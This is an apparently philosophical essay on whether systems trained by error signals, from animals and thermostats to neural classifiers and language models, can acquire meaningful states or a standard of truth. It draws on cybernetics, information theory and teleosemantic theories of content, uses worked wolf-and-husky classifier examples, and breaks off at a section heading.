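# Whether systems that learn from error signals can acquire standards of truth or meaning

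## What an error signal is and what would count as a standard of truth

Learning from error is a loop in which a system produces an output, a mechanism compares the output with a target, and the difference changes the system so that its later outputs fall closer to the target. An error signal is a number, computed from the output and the target, that drives this change. Animals learn this way at least some of the time. Artificial neural networks, including large language models, also learn this way. They consist of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength.

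Whether correction of this kind can do more than improve performance is a philosophical question that language models have made practical. An engineer can describe a trained network completely as a set of numbers adjusted to make another number smaller. People ordinarily say that the same network knows that Paris is in France, or that it is wrong about a date. The dispute is over when, if ever, the ordinary description is literally correct. It involves two questions. The first is whether a system shaped by error signals can have states that mean something and are true or false. The second is whether such a system can have a standard of truth of its own, or only a disposition to produce what its trainers rewarded.

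### Output, target, comparison, adjustment

A thermostat also compares a reading with a target, but the comparison only switches the heating on or off. In a learning system, the comparison leaves a lasting change in how the system responds. Much of the early evidence that error drives such changes came from animals. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes an experiment in which Leon Kamin taught rats that one cue predicted an outcome, waited until the learning levelled off, and then presented a second cue together with the first, followed by the same outcome. The rats learned nothing about the second cue. Evidently, they learned from the pairing of a cue and an outcome only when the outcome was at least partly unexpected.

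The Rescorla–Wagner model, which two psychologists published in 1972, turned this into a formula:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here ΔV is the change in the strength of one cue's association with the outcome, λ is the strength that the outcome supports, ΣV is the combined prediction from all the cues present, and α and β are how noticeable the cue and the outcome are. When the first cue already predicts the outcome fully, the bracket is zero and the second cue gains no strength.

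Neural networks learn by a related rule called gradient descent. Engineers define a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the target. They compute the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and then move every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

A classifier might sort photographs into wolves and dogs. Its last layer outputs a number z, the logit, and the classifier assigns "wolf" the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For one photograph, z is 0.405, so p is 0.6. The label y is 1 for "wolf" and 0 for "dog". The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the classifier assigned to the label.

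Suppose the label is "wolf". The loss is −ln 0.6 = 0.51. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logit is p − y, which is −0.4. A step of size 0.5 moves the logit to 0.405 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.605, and the probability of "wolf" rises to about 0.65. (For simplicity the step acts on the logit directly. In a real network an algorithm called backpropagation passes the −0.4 back through the layers, and each weight moves according to its share in the output.)

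Now suppose the photograph shows a wolf but an annotator has mistakenly labelled it "dog". The loss is −ln 0.4 = 0.92, the gradient is +0.6, the logit falls to 0.105, and the probability of "wolf" drops to about 0.53. The loss also drops, to about 0.75, so by the procedure's only measure this step is an improvement too. The arithmetic includes the label, as a 1 or a 0, but not the animal itself, and the procedure cannot check whether the label is right.

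If the training set holds hundreds of similar photographs with correct labels, they will usually outweigh one bad label, and the trained classifier will still classify the animal as a wolf. But this correction also comes from labels, so if the annotator had labeled every wolf in the set a dog, nothing in the training procedure would have detected the mistake.

### Where the target comes from

In supervised learning, which the wolf classifier uses, the target is a label that somebody attached to the input. Language models are first trained to predict the next word. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the target is the one that actually came next. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the target.

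Reinforcement learning replaces labels with rewards, which may arrive late. A chess program, for instance, learns only at the end of a game whether it won. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton and Barto introduced in the 1980s, gets round the delay by training the system to predict future reward. Write V(s) for the system's estimate of the reward still to come from situation s. After each move the error signal is the reward prediction error:

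δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward that has just arrived, s′ is the new situation, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. If the program values a position at 0.5, makes a move that earns nothing immediately, and values the next position at 0.7, then with γ = 1 the error is 0.2, and the program raises its estimate of the earlier position by some fraction of that. The target, r + γV(s′), is partly the program's own guess. Only the reward and the new situation come from outside.

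Brains may contain something like this quantity. Dudhabhate and Costa report that Schultz, Dayan and Montague recorded dopamine neurons in macaques. Between 55 and 80 percent of the neurons fired more at an unexpected reward, less when an expected reward did not arrive, and no differently at a reward that the animal fully expected. Later experiments replicated the pattern but also found dopamine signals that the standard formula does not explain, so the hypothesis that these neurons signal prediction error remains in dispute. If it is even roughly right, learning from error cannot by itself prevent a system from having meaningful states, since macaques presumably have them.

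Preference training, which helps turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, often has two stages. In the first, people or another model pick the better answer from each pair, and engineers fit a reward model to these choices. They commonly set the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))), where r is the reward model's score, so the difference between the two scores has the same role as the logit in the wolf example. In the second stage, they train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The target is a rater's choice in the first stage and a prediction of such choices in the second.

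With verifier rewards, a mechanical check replaces the rater. A unit test runs the program the model wrote, or a proof checker verifies its proof, and the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

With every one of these targets an output can match and still be false or faulty.

| Training | What the output is compared with | A bad output that would still match |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised classification | A label | "Dog", for a wolf that the annotator mislabelled |
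| Next-word prediction | The word that came next in the text | "Sydney", where the writer took it for the capital of Australia |
| Temporal-difference learning | The reward plus the next estimate | An inflated value for a position that leads to another inflated value |
| Preference training | A rater's choice, or a prediction of it | A fluent wrong answer that the rater did not check |
| Verifier reward | The result of a test | A program that passes every test and fails on an input that no test covers |

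### Whether these are one kind of feedback

The philosopher Rothschild (2026) argues in *The New Associationism*, an unpublished draft on what AI implies about human learning, that the differences between such targets are fairly shallow. A label matters, he says, because it lets the training process evaluate the current output and correct it, and other sources of evaluation can do this too. He arranges his cases by how much work it takes to obtain the feedback. Annotators have to label photographs by hand. When a system learns to predict the next word, the right answer is already in the text. Image generators learn to predict the noise in a corrupted picture, and the right answer is known because engineers added the noise. Temporal-difference learning has to construct its targets from later experience and the system's own later estimates. Every case uses the same adjustment down a gradient,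 and he quotes the psychologist Robert Rescorla's 1988 remark that a standard learning rule for networks was "virtually identical" to the Rescorla–Wagner model.

Rothschild concedes that the claim could easily be empty, because one can attach some evaluative signal to almost any learning problem. He finds it significant that so many problems have a version on which gradient descent succeeds in practice, though not all do. For example, he notes that general-purpose networks do not recover Newton's laws from observations of bodies that obey them unless engineers add special scaffolding.

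His examples do not include preference training or verifier rewards, but recent work in machine learning extends the point. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts next-word pretraining, fine-tuning on demonstrations and reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail check under a single loss, the negative log-probability of some target text. Only the target text differs: a corpus for pretraining, demonstrations for fine-tuning, and answers that passed the check, typically the model's own, for reinforcement learning. In practice, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and if a fraction p̂ of them pass, each passing answer receives the weight 1/p̂ and each failing answer receives zero. If 4 of 16 answers pass, for example, each passing answer receives a weight of 4. If none pass, that prompt does not change the model. The scheme also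 meets Rothschild's demand for feasibility. When Song and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model on reasoning puzzles, mixing the sources gave higher accuracy than training in separate stages with the same amount of compute.

The evidence for preference training is thinner and more formal. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) restates a general update rule for all training after pretraining. The rule multiplies the gradient of each word fragment's log-probability by a weight derived from a "reward model or evaluation rule", so human preferences and unit tests both enter the update through that weight.

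There is a real objection to calling all of this "evaluative", because reinforcement-learning researchers usually reserve that word for rewards. A label specifies the right answer whatever the learner answered, while a reward only scores the answer the learner gave, so the learner has to try alternatives to find a better one. *GFT* (2026) derives a connection between the two. Fine-tuning on a demonstration is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly and 0 for anything else, provided that each sample is weighted by one over the model's probability of producing it. If the model would produce a demonstration once in a million tries, the weight is a million. A reward that sparse is close to useless if training has to wait for the model to produce the demonstration by chance.

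So Rothschild's category covers procedures that vary widely in how well they work, but it still seems the right category for questions about truth. Labels, ratings and test results all enter the update as numbers, and none is guaranteed to be accurate. If they bear differently on truth, the difference must come mostly from how each number is produced, how well it correlates with the facts, and which answers the learner happens to try.

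### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Arguments about whether a network "knows" something tend to run together four questions:

- Does the system have states with content? The content of a state is what it is about and what it says to be so, as a belief may be about a wolf and say that the wolf is nearby.
- Are its outputs reliably true?
- Does something inside it track truth? An internal quantity tracks truth if it varies with whether a claim is true, even in cases where truth comes apart from its usual companions, such as how often people repeat the claim.
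- Does it hold itself to a standard of truth? For this the system itself would have to treat its own states as right or wrong according to how things are.

A system can be reliable, mean something, track the truth or hold itself to a standard of truth, and doing one of these does not guarantee doing the others. A good thermometer is reliable, but on most accounts its readings have meaning only because people interpret them. A language model trained to lie gives false answers, but it may need an internal state that tracks the truth to avoid it so consistently. A conscientious student with a bad textbook holds herself to a standard of truth but gets the answers wrong.

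In *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?*, Thalmann (2026) reaches a similarly divided conclusion about CLERE, a case-study network that learns from error. Thalmann argues that its outputs can carry knowledge when it is used within a well-run practice that checks its reliability. But in Thalmann's view, continual learning from curated data does not make the network a participant in a practice, answerable to its norms, and the competence belongs primarily to the people and institutions that train, validate and correct it. The wolf example fits this view because whoever notices the bad label is not part of the gradient step, though this does not rule out an artificial system noticing it.

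### Why content requires the possibility of error

A state can be true only if it has content. The usual minimum test for content is whether the state can misrepresent, which means keeping the same content when the world doesn't match it. The belief that there is a wolf outside is correct only if there is a wolf outside. That correctness condition stays the same when the animal turns out to be a husky, so the belief is false and not simply a belief about huskies. Tree rings don't meet this test. Their number correlates with the tree's age, so a forester can estimate the age from them, but if an odd season produces two rings in one year, the error is in the forester's estimate and not in the rings.

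A unit inside the classifier might become active for wolves and also for huskies in snow. We could say that it represents wolves and is wrong about the huskies, or that it represents wolves-or-huskies-in-snow and is right every time. The correlations alone can't settle which description is correct, because the second fits them perfectly. If a state meant whatever activated it, it could never be wrong, and it would be hard to see how it represented one thing rather than another. Something else must determine what it represents, and theories of meaning differ on whether a history of training can do so.

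The word "error" can be confusing here because it can refer to loss, which is the distance from a target, or to misrepresentation, which is a mismatch between a content and the world. In the worked example, the classifier leaned towards "wolf" when the picture showed a wolf, but the mistaken label gave it a larger loss than the correct label would have, 0.92 against 0.51. The words "wolf" and "dog" also belong to the people who built the classifier, while the computation contains a 1 and a 0. If the engineers swapped the two names on their list, every true output would become false, even though the weights stayed the same.

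### What the standard would be a standard of

A system can have a false state without treating its falsehood as a fault. What treating it as a fault would require depends partly on what truth is. On a correspondence view, a statement is true when it stands in the right relation to the facts. A system with a standard of truth would then need states linked in some way to the things they are about, and it would have to treat a mismatch between the two as a reason to revise. Agreement with a label would matter only as evidence that a state matches what it is about.

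Deflationists deny that truth is a substantial relation of this kind. They hold that to say "snow is white" is true is just to say that snow is white. The word "true" is useful in sentences like "Everything she told you is true", where the speaker cannot list the claims. On this view, a system would not need to detect anything beyond the snow itself. It would hold itself to truth if it treated each of its claims as a mistake when things turned out otherwise, for example if it had said that snow is white and snow turned out to be another colour.

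Deflationism may not require much less of a machine than a correspondence theory does, even though it requires no general concept of truth and no internal measure of it. The system must still mean something by "snow is white", and it must revise that claim because of the colour of snow, not because a rater disapproved. On both views, being true is different from matching the target. The views might differ on a system that reliably corrected itself on every subject it dealt with but had no single internal state common to all the claims it got right. A deflationist could say that this system had a standard of truth, while some correspondence theorists would also require it to represent, in some form, the fit between its claims and the facts.

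## Cybernetics: feedback, purpose and information

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, took shape in the 1940s. Its founders tried to explain purpose, which seems to require a mind, using only error signals. If they had succeeded, error signals might also have helped explain meaning and truth, because a machine with a goal can fail to reach it, and that failure looks like a simple way of being wrong.

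### Purpose as control by error

Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces cybernetics to the wartime attempt by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they generalised from this work to an account of purposeful behaviour. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) considers only an object's inputs and outputs and ignores its internal organisation. It defines behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, which is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event. A torpedo that steers itself towards a ship meets this definition, but a clock does not, even though its maker built it for a purpose, because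 there is no final condition towards which it moves.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) defines behaviour as purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to a goal. The paper admits that this is vague and uses feedback to make it more precise. In negative feedback, the difference between an object's present state and its goal controls what the object does next, so as to reduce that difference. The paper calls purposeful behaviour controlled in this way "teleological". A cat chasing a mouse corrects its course as it runs, and it also predicts where the mouse will be and heads there. A snake, however, may strike at a frog too quickly to correct its course on the way.

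Rosenblueth and colleagues also drew a hypothesis about the brain from the comparison between animals and machines. A light-seeking machine that overcorrects will swing past its goal, receive a stronger signal from the other side, and swing back further each time until it misses altogether. In a very similar way, when patients with cerebellar disease lift a glass of water, their hand shakes more widely as the glass nears the mouth. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore proposed that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

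The definition of error in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" is ambiguous in a way that matters for truth. The paper describes error as the difference between the object's state and the final state "interpreted as the purpose", which suggests a distance in the world, such as the one between a torpedo and its target ship. But the torpedo can steer only by the signals it receives. If the ship drops a noisemaker and the torpedo follows the noise, the error that drives the steering shrinks while the distance to the ship grows.

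### Missing pins and weighted wheels

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor objected to almost every term in the definition. He noted, for example, that a motionless object surrounded by moving ones would count as "behaving". *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025), a thesis on purpose in biology, recounts two objections that are harder to fix by rewording.

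One objection is that the definition attributes purposes too easily. Rosenblueth and colleagues gave the roulette wheel as an example of a machine designed to have no purpose. If someone adds a weight to the wheel so that it favours one number, it now tends towards a final condition and so seems to have acquired a purpose. By the same definition, a clock that happens to break down at midnight on the first of January also seems to have a purpose.

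The other objection concerns goals that do not exist. Ralph Barton Perry, a philosopher at Harvard, had already described the problem in 1918. Someone hunting for a pin isn't responding to any particular pin, and can keep hunting when there is none. In that case no signals come from the goal, and there is no distance to it that could shrink.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their paper. According to Nahas, they revised their classification to include passive purposeful behaviour, such as that of a compass needle or a weighted roulette, and so accepted a consequence that Taylor had thought absurd. They still insisted that an observer must be able to recognise purpose from the act, not from the structure of the thing that acts. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes their example of a car that follows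 a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being or a mechanism was steering.

Perhaps there is no important difference while the man is on the road. If he has already gone home, though, the car's movements may not settle what it is looking for. Taylor's own account appealed to the agent's desires and beliefs, which deals with the missing pin easily because people can want and believe in things that do not exist. But beliefs already have content, so anyone who explains purpose by belief cannot then use purpose to explain how a state comes to be about anything.

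An answer with fewer drawbacks is to look inside the machine. Wimsatt, in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, notes that critics like Taylor mainly attacked the decision to treat the system as a black box. Consider a thermostat set to 40 °C in a house with a weak boiler. The room never reaches 40 °C, so the goal exists nowhere in the environment. But the set point is a physical setting in the device, and the error is a real quantity, 40 minus the reading. A stored reference value can therefore take the place of a missing goal. Requiring one also seems to exclude the weighted wheel, which stores no such value.

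It is harder to say whether comparing the temperature with a stored set point gives the thermostat a goal of its own. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau considers a marble in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom from any direction although nobody thinks it is seeking the bottom. Ernest Nagel proposed extra conditions to exclude such cases, but Bedau describes slightly more complicated objects that meet them. For example, a pendulum with a steel bob hanging over a magnet meets the condition that at least two independent forces must restore the state. Bedau thinks the whole approach fails because it tries to define goals without mentioning value. Requiring a comparator with a stored reference is a stronger condition than the ones in these examples, but his diagnosis still partly applies, because the householder, not the thermostat, has a reason to want the room at 20 °C. Nahas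 reports that Hans Jonas made a similar point when he accused cybernetics of confusing serving a purpose with carrying one out.

### The homeostat and its limits

A thermostat always responds to cold in the same way. In the late 1940s, the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to show how an animal might change the way it responds. He started from what he called essential variables, quantities such as body temperature or blood sugar that must stay within limits for the animal to survive.

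The homeostat had four units, each with a pivoting magnet that represented an essential variable. The angle of each magnet determined the current that its unit sent to the others. Depending on the connections, the four magnets either settled near the centre or swung to their extremes. Each unit also had a stepping switch with 25 positions, and each position set a different connection strength, which Ashby had drawn from a table of random numbers. A relay moved the switch to its next position only when the unit's magnet went beyond its limits. The four switches together gave 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. Ashby could reverse a connection by hand, and the machine would step through settings until it reached one that was stable with the connection reversed.

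The homeostat's random resetting is closer to learning than what a thermostat does, but its error signal is much cruder than a gradient, which has a direction and a size. The relay signals only that a magnet has crossed a limit, and the next setting is arbitrary. Random stepping would need about ten tries on average if one combination in ten were stable, and about 100,000 if only one in 100,000 were.

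Ashby also chose the limits. The machine could change its connections, but it could not change the angle at which the relay tripped or treat that angle as a mistake. An animal's limits seem less arbitrary, since a mammal whose temperature goes far outside its range will die whatever an observer thinks. At a conference in 1952, Ashby described the organism as a mechanism whose fundamental task was "keeping itself alive". Yet he compared its regulation to keeping a ship's dials within a range, which, Nahas objects, has nothing to do with the ship's continued existence. That objection may be a little harsh, since a boiler that exceeds its pressure limit can sink a ship, but engineers still decide where to mark the limit on the dial.

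Survival can supply a reference value that no designer chose. But this value is a standard for the state of the body, and a belief can help an animal meet it without being true. A rabbit that bolts at every rustle usually does so when there is no predator, but it may live longer than one that waits to check.

### Information without meaning

Another possible source of content was information, which the cyberneticians took to be what signals carry. In 1948 the engineer Claude Shannon published a theory that measures it by improbability. A message with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, and the average for a source is its entropy:

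H = −Σ p log₂ p

Suppose a weather station sends one of four equally likely reports: calm, rain, snow or storm. Each report carries 2 bits, even if the observer mistakenly reports a storm on a calm day, or the receiver has the wrong codebook and reads "storm" as "snow". Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his measure of information. The engineer has to build a channel that will work for whichever message somebody selects, so the measure depends on how many alternatives there are and how probable each one is.

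The loss in next-word prediction is the same quantity with a natural logarithm instead of log₂, and it also does not measure whether the text is true.

Shannon's theory also contains a measure that looks more like aboutness: mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A working thermometer's reading has high mutual information with the temperature of the room. But so does the reading of a thermometer that is always 5 degrees too high, or one whose scale runs backwards, because somebody who knew how the instrument behaved could recover the temperature. Mutual information is also symmetrical, so the room's temperature carries as much information about the reading as the reading carries about the temperature. High mutual information therefore shows that two variables vary together, but not whether one misrepresents the other.

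The British physicist Donald MacKay tried to bring meaning back by considering how a message affects its receiver. A driver who is told that a bridge is closed may do nothing at the time, but she is now ready to take another route if she needs to cross the river. MacKay called such dispositions states of conditional readiness. He defined the meaning of a message to a receiver as its selective function on the range of these states, or roughly, how it changes what the receiver is ready to do in various circumstances. He distinguished this from the meaning the sender intends and from the conventional meaning, which is the effect on a standard receiver. On this account, a misunderstanding occurs when the message selects a different state of readiness from the one the sender intended.

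This definition goes well beyond Shannon's measure of information, because two reports of 2 bits each can prepare the receiver for different things. Differently worded reports can also prepare her for the same thing. The definition applies naturally to neural networks too, since a training label changes how a classifier will respond to later photographs.

The selective effect of a message on its receiver's readiness to act does not determine what would make the message true. "The bridge is closed" makes a driver ready to take a detour even if the bridge is open. A false message should still have a meaning, but the account also needs to specify when the message is true. Appealing to the conditions under which this readiness serves the driver's goals does not identify the right condition, because a detour would also serve them if the bridge were open but jammed with traffic. It also relies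 on the driver's goals, and feedback had not explained where goals come from.

### How little a good regulator has to know

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published a theorem that is much weaker than its title, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, suggests. If the title were true in the ordinary sense of "model", successful control would guarantee some kind of representation.

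The theorem concerns a system that takes states s with fixed probabilities, a regulator that receives the state and makes a response r, possibly at random, and a fixed rule that gives the outcome z for each pair of s and r. A regulator is good if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes. According to the theorem, the simplest regulators that achieve this minimum make one definite response to each state, so r is a function of s.

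Suppose the temperature outside is 5, 10 or 15 °C with equal probability, and a heater can add 0, 5, 10 or 15 degrees. A regulator that adds 15 degrees when it is 5 °C outside, 10 when it is 10 °C and 5 when it is 15 °C keeps the house at 20 °C. The house's temperature never varies, so its entropy is zero. If the regulator instead adds either 15 or 10 degrees at random, with equal probability, when it is 5 °C outside, the house is at 20 °C five times in six and at 15 °C one time in six, and the entropy rises to 0.65 bits.

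The proof generalises this. If a regulator mixes responses that lead to different outcomes in the same state, it can always lower the entropy by moving probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one (or in either direction, if they are equally common). A best regulator therefore produces just one outcome for each state. Several responses may lead to that outcome, but switching among them doesn't lower the entropy, so the simplest best regulator uses only one response for each state.

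The "model" in the example is a table with three entries: 5 → 15, 10 → 10 and 15 → 5. A model in this sense need not distinguish the states. In a perfectly insulated house, the best policy might be the same response in all weathers, and under the theorem that constant response would still be a model of the weather. The theorem also assumes that the regulator receives the true state of the system, so it cannot explain how a system comes to register its surroundings accurately. It covers a single round of response, without memory or learning, and the response has no effect on the state.

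The theorem's definition of "good" matters most for the question of a standard, because it requires only that the outcome be constant. A regulator that adds 10, 5 and 0 degrees keeps the house at 15 °C with zero entropy, so it scores as well as the one that keeps it at 20 °C. The theorem also isn't really about error signals. Conant and Ashby considered control by error inferior because an error has to occur before the regulator can respond to it.

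### A thermostat with a faulty sensor

A thermostat's error signal measures the difference between the set point and the sensor's reading, even when the reading is wrong. Suppose the set point is 20 °C, but the sensor hangs above a lamp and always reads 5 degrees too high. The room starts at 10 °C. For simplicity, ignore heat lost through the walls and assume that heating and cooling together change the room's temperature at each step by half the measured error.

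| Step | Room (°C) | Reading (°C) | Error: 20 − reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 13.75 | 18.75 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 14.4 | 19.4 | 0.6 |
| Eventually | 15 | 20 | 0 |

The loop has brought the reading to the set point, but the room is 5 degrees too cold. Running the loop for longer, fitting a more powerful boiler or using a better rule for adjusting the heat would not help. Once the loop settles, its signals are the same as those of a sound thermostat in a room at 20 °C, so no procedure that uses only the reading and the set point can distinguish the two situations. The mislabelled wolf was the same sort of case.

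A purely behavioural account of goals makes this worse. Bedau points out that if a system's goal is whatever state it reliably returns to, a malfunctioning system is just directed to the wrong goal. If someone opens a window, the faulty thermostat will bring the room back to 15 °C, so on this account it works well as a thermostat for 15 °C. To call it faulty, we need an independent reason to say it should hold the room at 20 °C, and the obvious one is that its makers and owner intended it to. For systems without makers, some philosophers look to selected functions, the effects for which evolution or learning preserved a mechanism.

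The American control theorist William Powers concluded more generally from loops like this one that organisms control their perceptual input and not their motor output, as Richard Marken summarises in his foreword to Powers's 1989 collection *Living Control Systems*. Organisms vary their actions, often a great deal, to keep what they perceive close to an internal reference despite outside disturbances. Powers also proposed a way to identify the variable a system controls. The experimenter disturbs a candidate variable and checks whether the system acts to cancel the disturbance.

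Opening a window changes both the room temperature and the thermostat's reading, and the loop restores both, so this test cannot show which one the thermostat controls. Suppose instead that someone fits a brighter bulb in the lamp, which warms the sensor by another 3 degrees without warming the rest of the room. The reading rises to 23 °C, and the thermostat cools the room until the reading returns to 20 °C, by which time the room is at 12 °C. This shows that the thermostat controls the reading rather than the room temperature. A working thermostat would do the same if someone put a lamp under it, so Powers's description applies to control in general and not just to broken devices.

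If a lamp makes a thermostat read 5 degrees too high, someone in the house can notice the cold and turn the dial up to 25 °C, which brings the room to 20. In Powers's theory, an organism does something like this internally, with a hierarchy of control systems in which higher levels set the references for lower ones, so one loop can correct for a fault in another. But the householder's loop controls how warm the room feels, and a fever can make a warm room feel cold. A second thermometer would also help, since a gap of 5 degrees between the readings would show that at least one was wrong, though not which one. If both thermometers were over the same lamp, however, they might agree and both be wrong.

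A system that controls only its perceptions may still have states about the world. People cannot compare their perceptions with an unperceived room either, yet they have beliefs about rooms. Powers's argument shows that error correction alone does not make a state be about the room, but it leaves open that something more could. When two thermometers give different readings, people usually try to work out the temperature of the room. They move one of the thermometers, look for a lamp that might be warming it, and may decide that the reading they had relied on was false. A thermostat with a second sensor and a rule for averaging the two readings could still do none of this.

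### Two things that "error" has measured

Statisticians were using the word "error" long before cybernetics, to mean the distance between a measurement and the true value. *Loss* (Campolo, 2025) compares their concept with the one in machine learning. Astronomers who measured the position of a star several times got several answers. From the late sixteenth century, observers increasingly took the mean of such measurements instead of picking the best one, and by the early nineteenth century mathematicians had a theory of how errors were distributed around the true value. Because the true value was unknown, nobody could observe an error directly.

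Campolo finds a change in the concept of error in the work of Frank Rosenblatt, the psychologist who introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1958. In a later report Rosenblatt wrote that he had to re-examine the concept, and he defined error as the difference between the response obtained and the response desired, both of which are known. Campolo describes this as a shift from an epistemology of uncertainty towards normativity, in which error stopped measuring how far an observation lay from an unknown fact and came to measure how far a machine's behaviour was from what someone wanted.

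When the faulty thermostat settles, its error in Rosenblatt's sense, which is the only kind available to the feedback loop, is zero, while its error in the astronomers' sense is 5 degrees.

A smaller loss will generally bring a network closer to the facts when the desired response is a careful measurement, such as a temperature reading from a well-calibrated instrument. Engineers also test trained models on examples held out of training, and Campolo notes that they take success there as a sign that the model has captured something about the process that produced the data. But that process includes the measuring and labelling. If every temperature in the archive comes from the sensor above the lamp, the held-out readings will also be 5 degrees too high. Averaging the readings would reduce random scatter but leave this constant bias.

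Feedback therefore gives a machine a measure of its error relative to a reference value. This error exists whether or not anyone observes it, and it can drive behaviour and leave lasting changes. But the comparison does not determine whether the reference value comes from an engineer's dial, an animal's needs or a rater's opinion. Nor does it determine whether the signal being compared, such as a thermostat's reading, is about the room or merely caused by it.

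## Theories in which learning fixes what a state represents

Many philosophers have tried to explain what a state represents by what evolution or learning kept it for. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, dates the heyday of this work to 1980–1995. These philosophers aimed to explain content by causes, correlations and selection, without relying on anybody who interprets the state. If a theory of this kind is right, a history of correction could give a machine states that are true or false.

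A real classifier makes a good test case. For *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), computer scientists deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it output "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

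Let W be the state that makes a classifier answer "wolf". A husky in snow turns W on, and whether that is a mistake depends on what W represents.

### A state that means whatever causes it

In 1981 the American philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that an internal state N indicates a condition F only if F always holds when N occurs, or P(F | N) = 1. Suppose 100 photographs turn on an internal state W, 70 of wolves in snow and 30 of huskies in snow. Then P(wolf | W) is 0.7, so W does not indicate wolves. But P(wolf or husky in snow | W) is 1, and so is P(snow | W). If a white goat turned W on tomorrow, we could add white goats to "wolf or husky in snow", and the probability would still be 1.

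Jerry Fodor pressed this difficulty, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. A state that means whatever causes it can never misrepresent anything.

Dretske proposed that a state means whatever it correlated with perfectly while the system was learning. The state misrepresents when something else triggers it later, in a different environment. For example, someone who learned to recognise ducks where there were no decoys might later see a decoy and mistake it for a duck.

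This account doesn't settle whether the classifier was wrong about the husky. The trained classifier presumably got all 20 training photographs right, and in those photographs W occurred with wolves, snow, and wolves in snow. Applying W to the husky in snow is an error if W means wolf, but not if it means snow. Only a training photograph of a wolf on grass or a husky in snow could have separated the two meanings, and the researchers had deliberately left out both.

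The theory also assumes an unrealistic kind of learning. Buckner points out that learners make mistakes during training, that their surroundings are noisy, and that they may go on improving for decades, so there is rarely a period of perfect correlation followed by a period of use. A classifier does have a last training step, but engineers decide when it happens. Suppose they stop training on Monday, show the classifier a husky in snow on Tuesday, and resume training with the same photograph on Wednesday. The response on Tuesday can count as a misrepresentation, but the same response on Wednesday helps determine W's meaning and spoils the perfect correlation with wolves.

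### Recruitment by reinforcement

By 1988 Dretske had a more flexible account, which relies on a distinction between two kinds of cause. When somebody presses a doorbell, the press is the triggering cause of the ring, and the wiring, which explains why a press rings the bell at all, is the structuring cause. In an animal, reinforcement sets up the connection. It gives an internal state control over a movement because the state indicated something, such as the presence of food, that made the movement beneficial. From then on the state has the function of indicating that thing, and it can fail to do so.

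These theories face a problem because a state usually indicates several things at once. Buckner imagines a bird whose pecking depends on a state that indicates, to different degrees, houseflies, flies, prey and small dark moving specks. Reinforcement depends only on how closely a stimulus correlates with reward, and all four correlate with it to some extent. Dretske himself recognized that if the state's function is indeterminate, we can excuse any apparent error by changing our account of what the state was supposed to indicate.

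A simplified version of the wolf training, with only two features, shows how this happens. The snow feature is +2 when there is snow and −2 when there is none. The animal feature is +0.5 for a wolf and −0.5 for a husky, which is weaker because the background fills more of the picture. The logit is the sum of each feature times its weight. Both weights start at zero, so every photograph initially gets a probability of 0.5. The gradient for each weight is (p − y) times the feature, where p is the predicted probability and y is the label.

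| Photograph | p − y | Gradient, snow weight | Gradient, animal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow (label 1) | −0.5 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Husky on grass (label 0) | +0.5 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Sum | | −2 | −0.5 |

A step of size 0.5 makes the snow weight 1 and the animal weight 0.25. A husky in snow now has a logit of 2 − 0.125 = 1.875, so the classifier gives it a 0.87 probability of being a wolf, while a wolf on grass gets only 0.13. Both features separated the training photographs perfectly, but snow came to dominate because it was the larger signal.

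It is therefore unclear whether W was recruited because it indicates snow or because it indicates wolves. Training reduced the loss mostly through the snow feature, which suggests that W means snow and is right about the husky. But snow helped reduce the loss only because the labels followed the animals and the wolves happened to be standing in snow, which suggests that W means wolf and is wrong about the husky. A full explanation of the training includes both facts, and Dretske's condition does not determine which one fixes W's function.

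### What the user of the state needs

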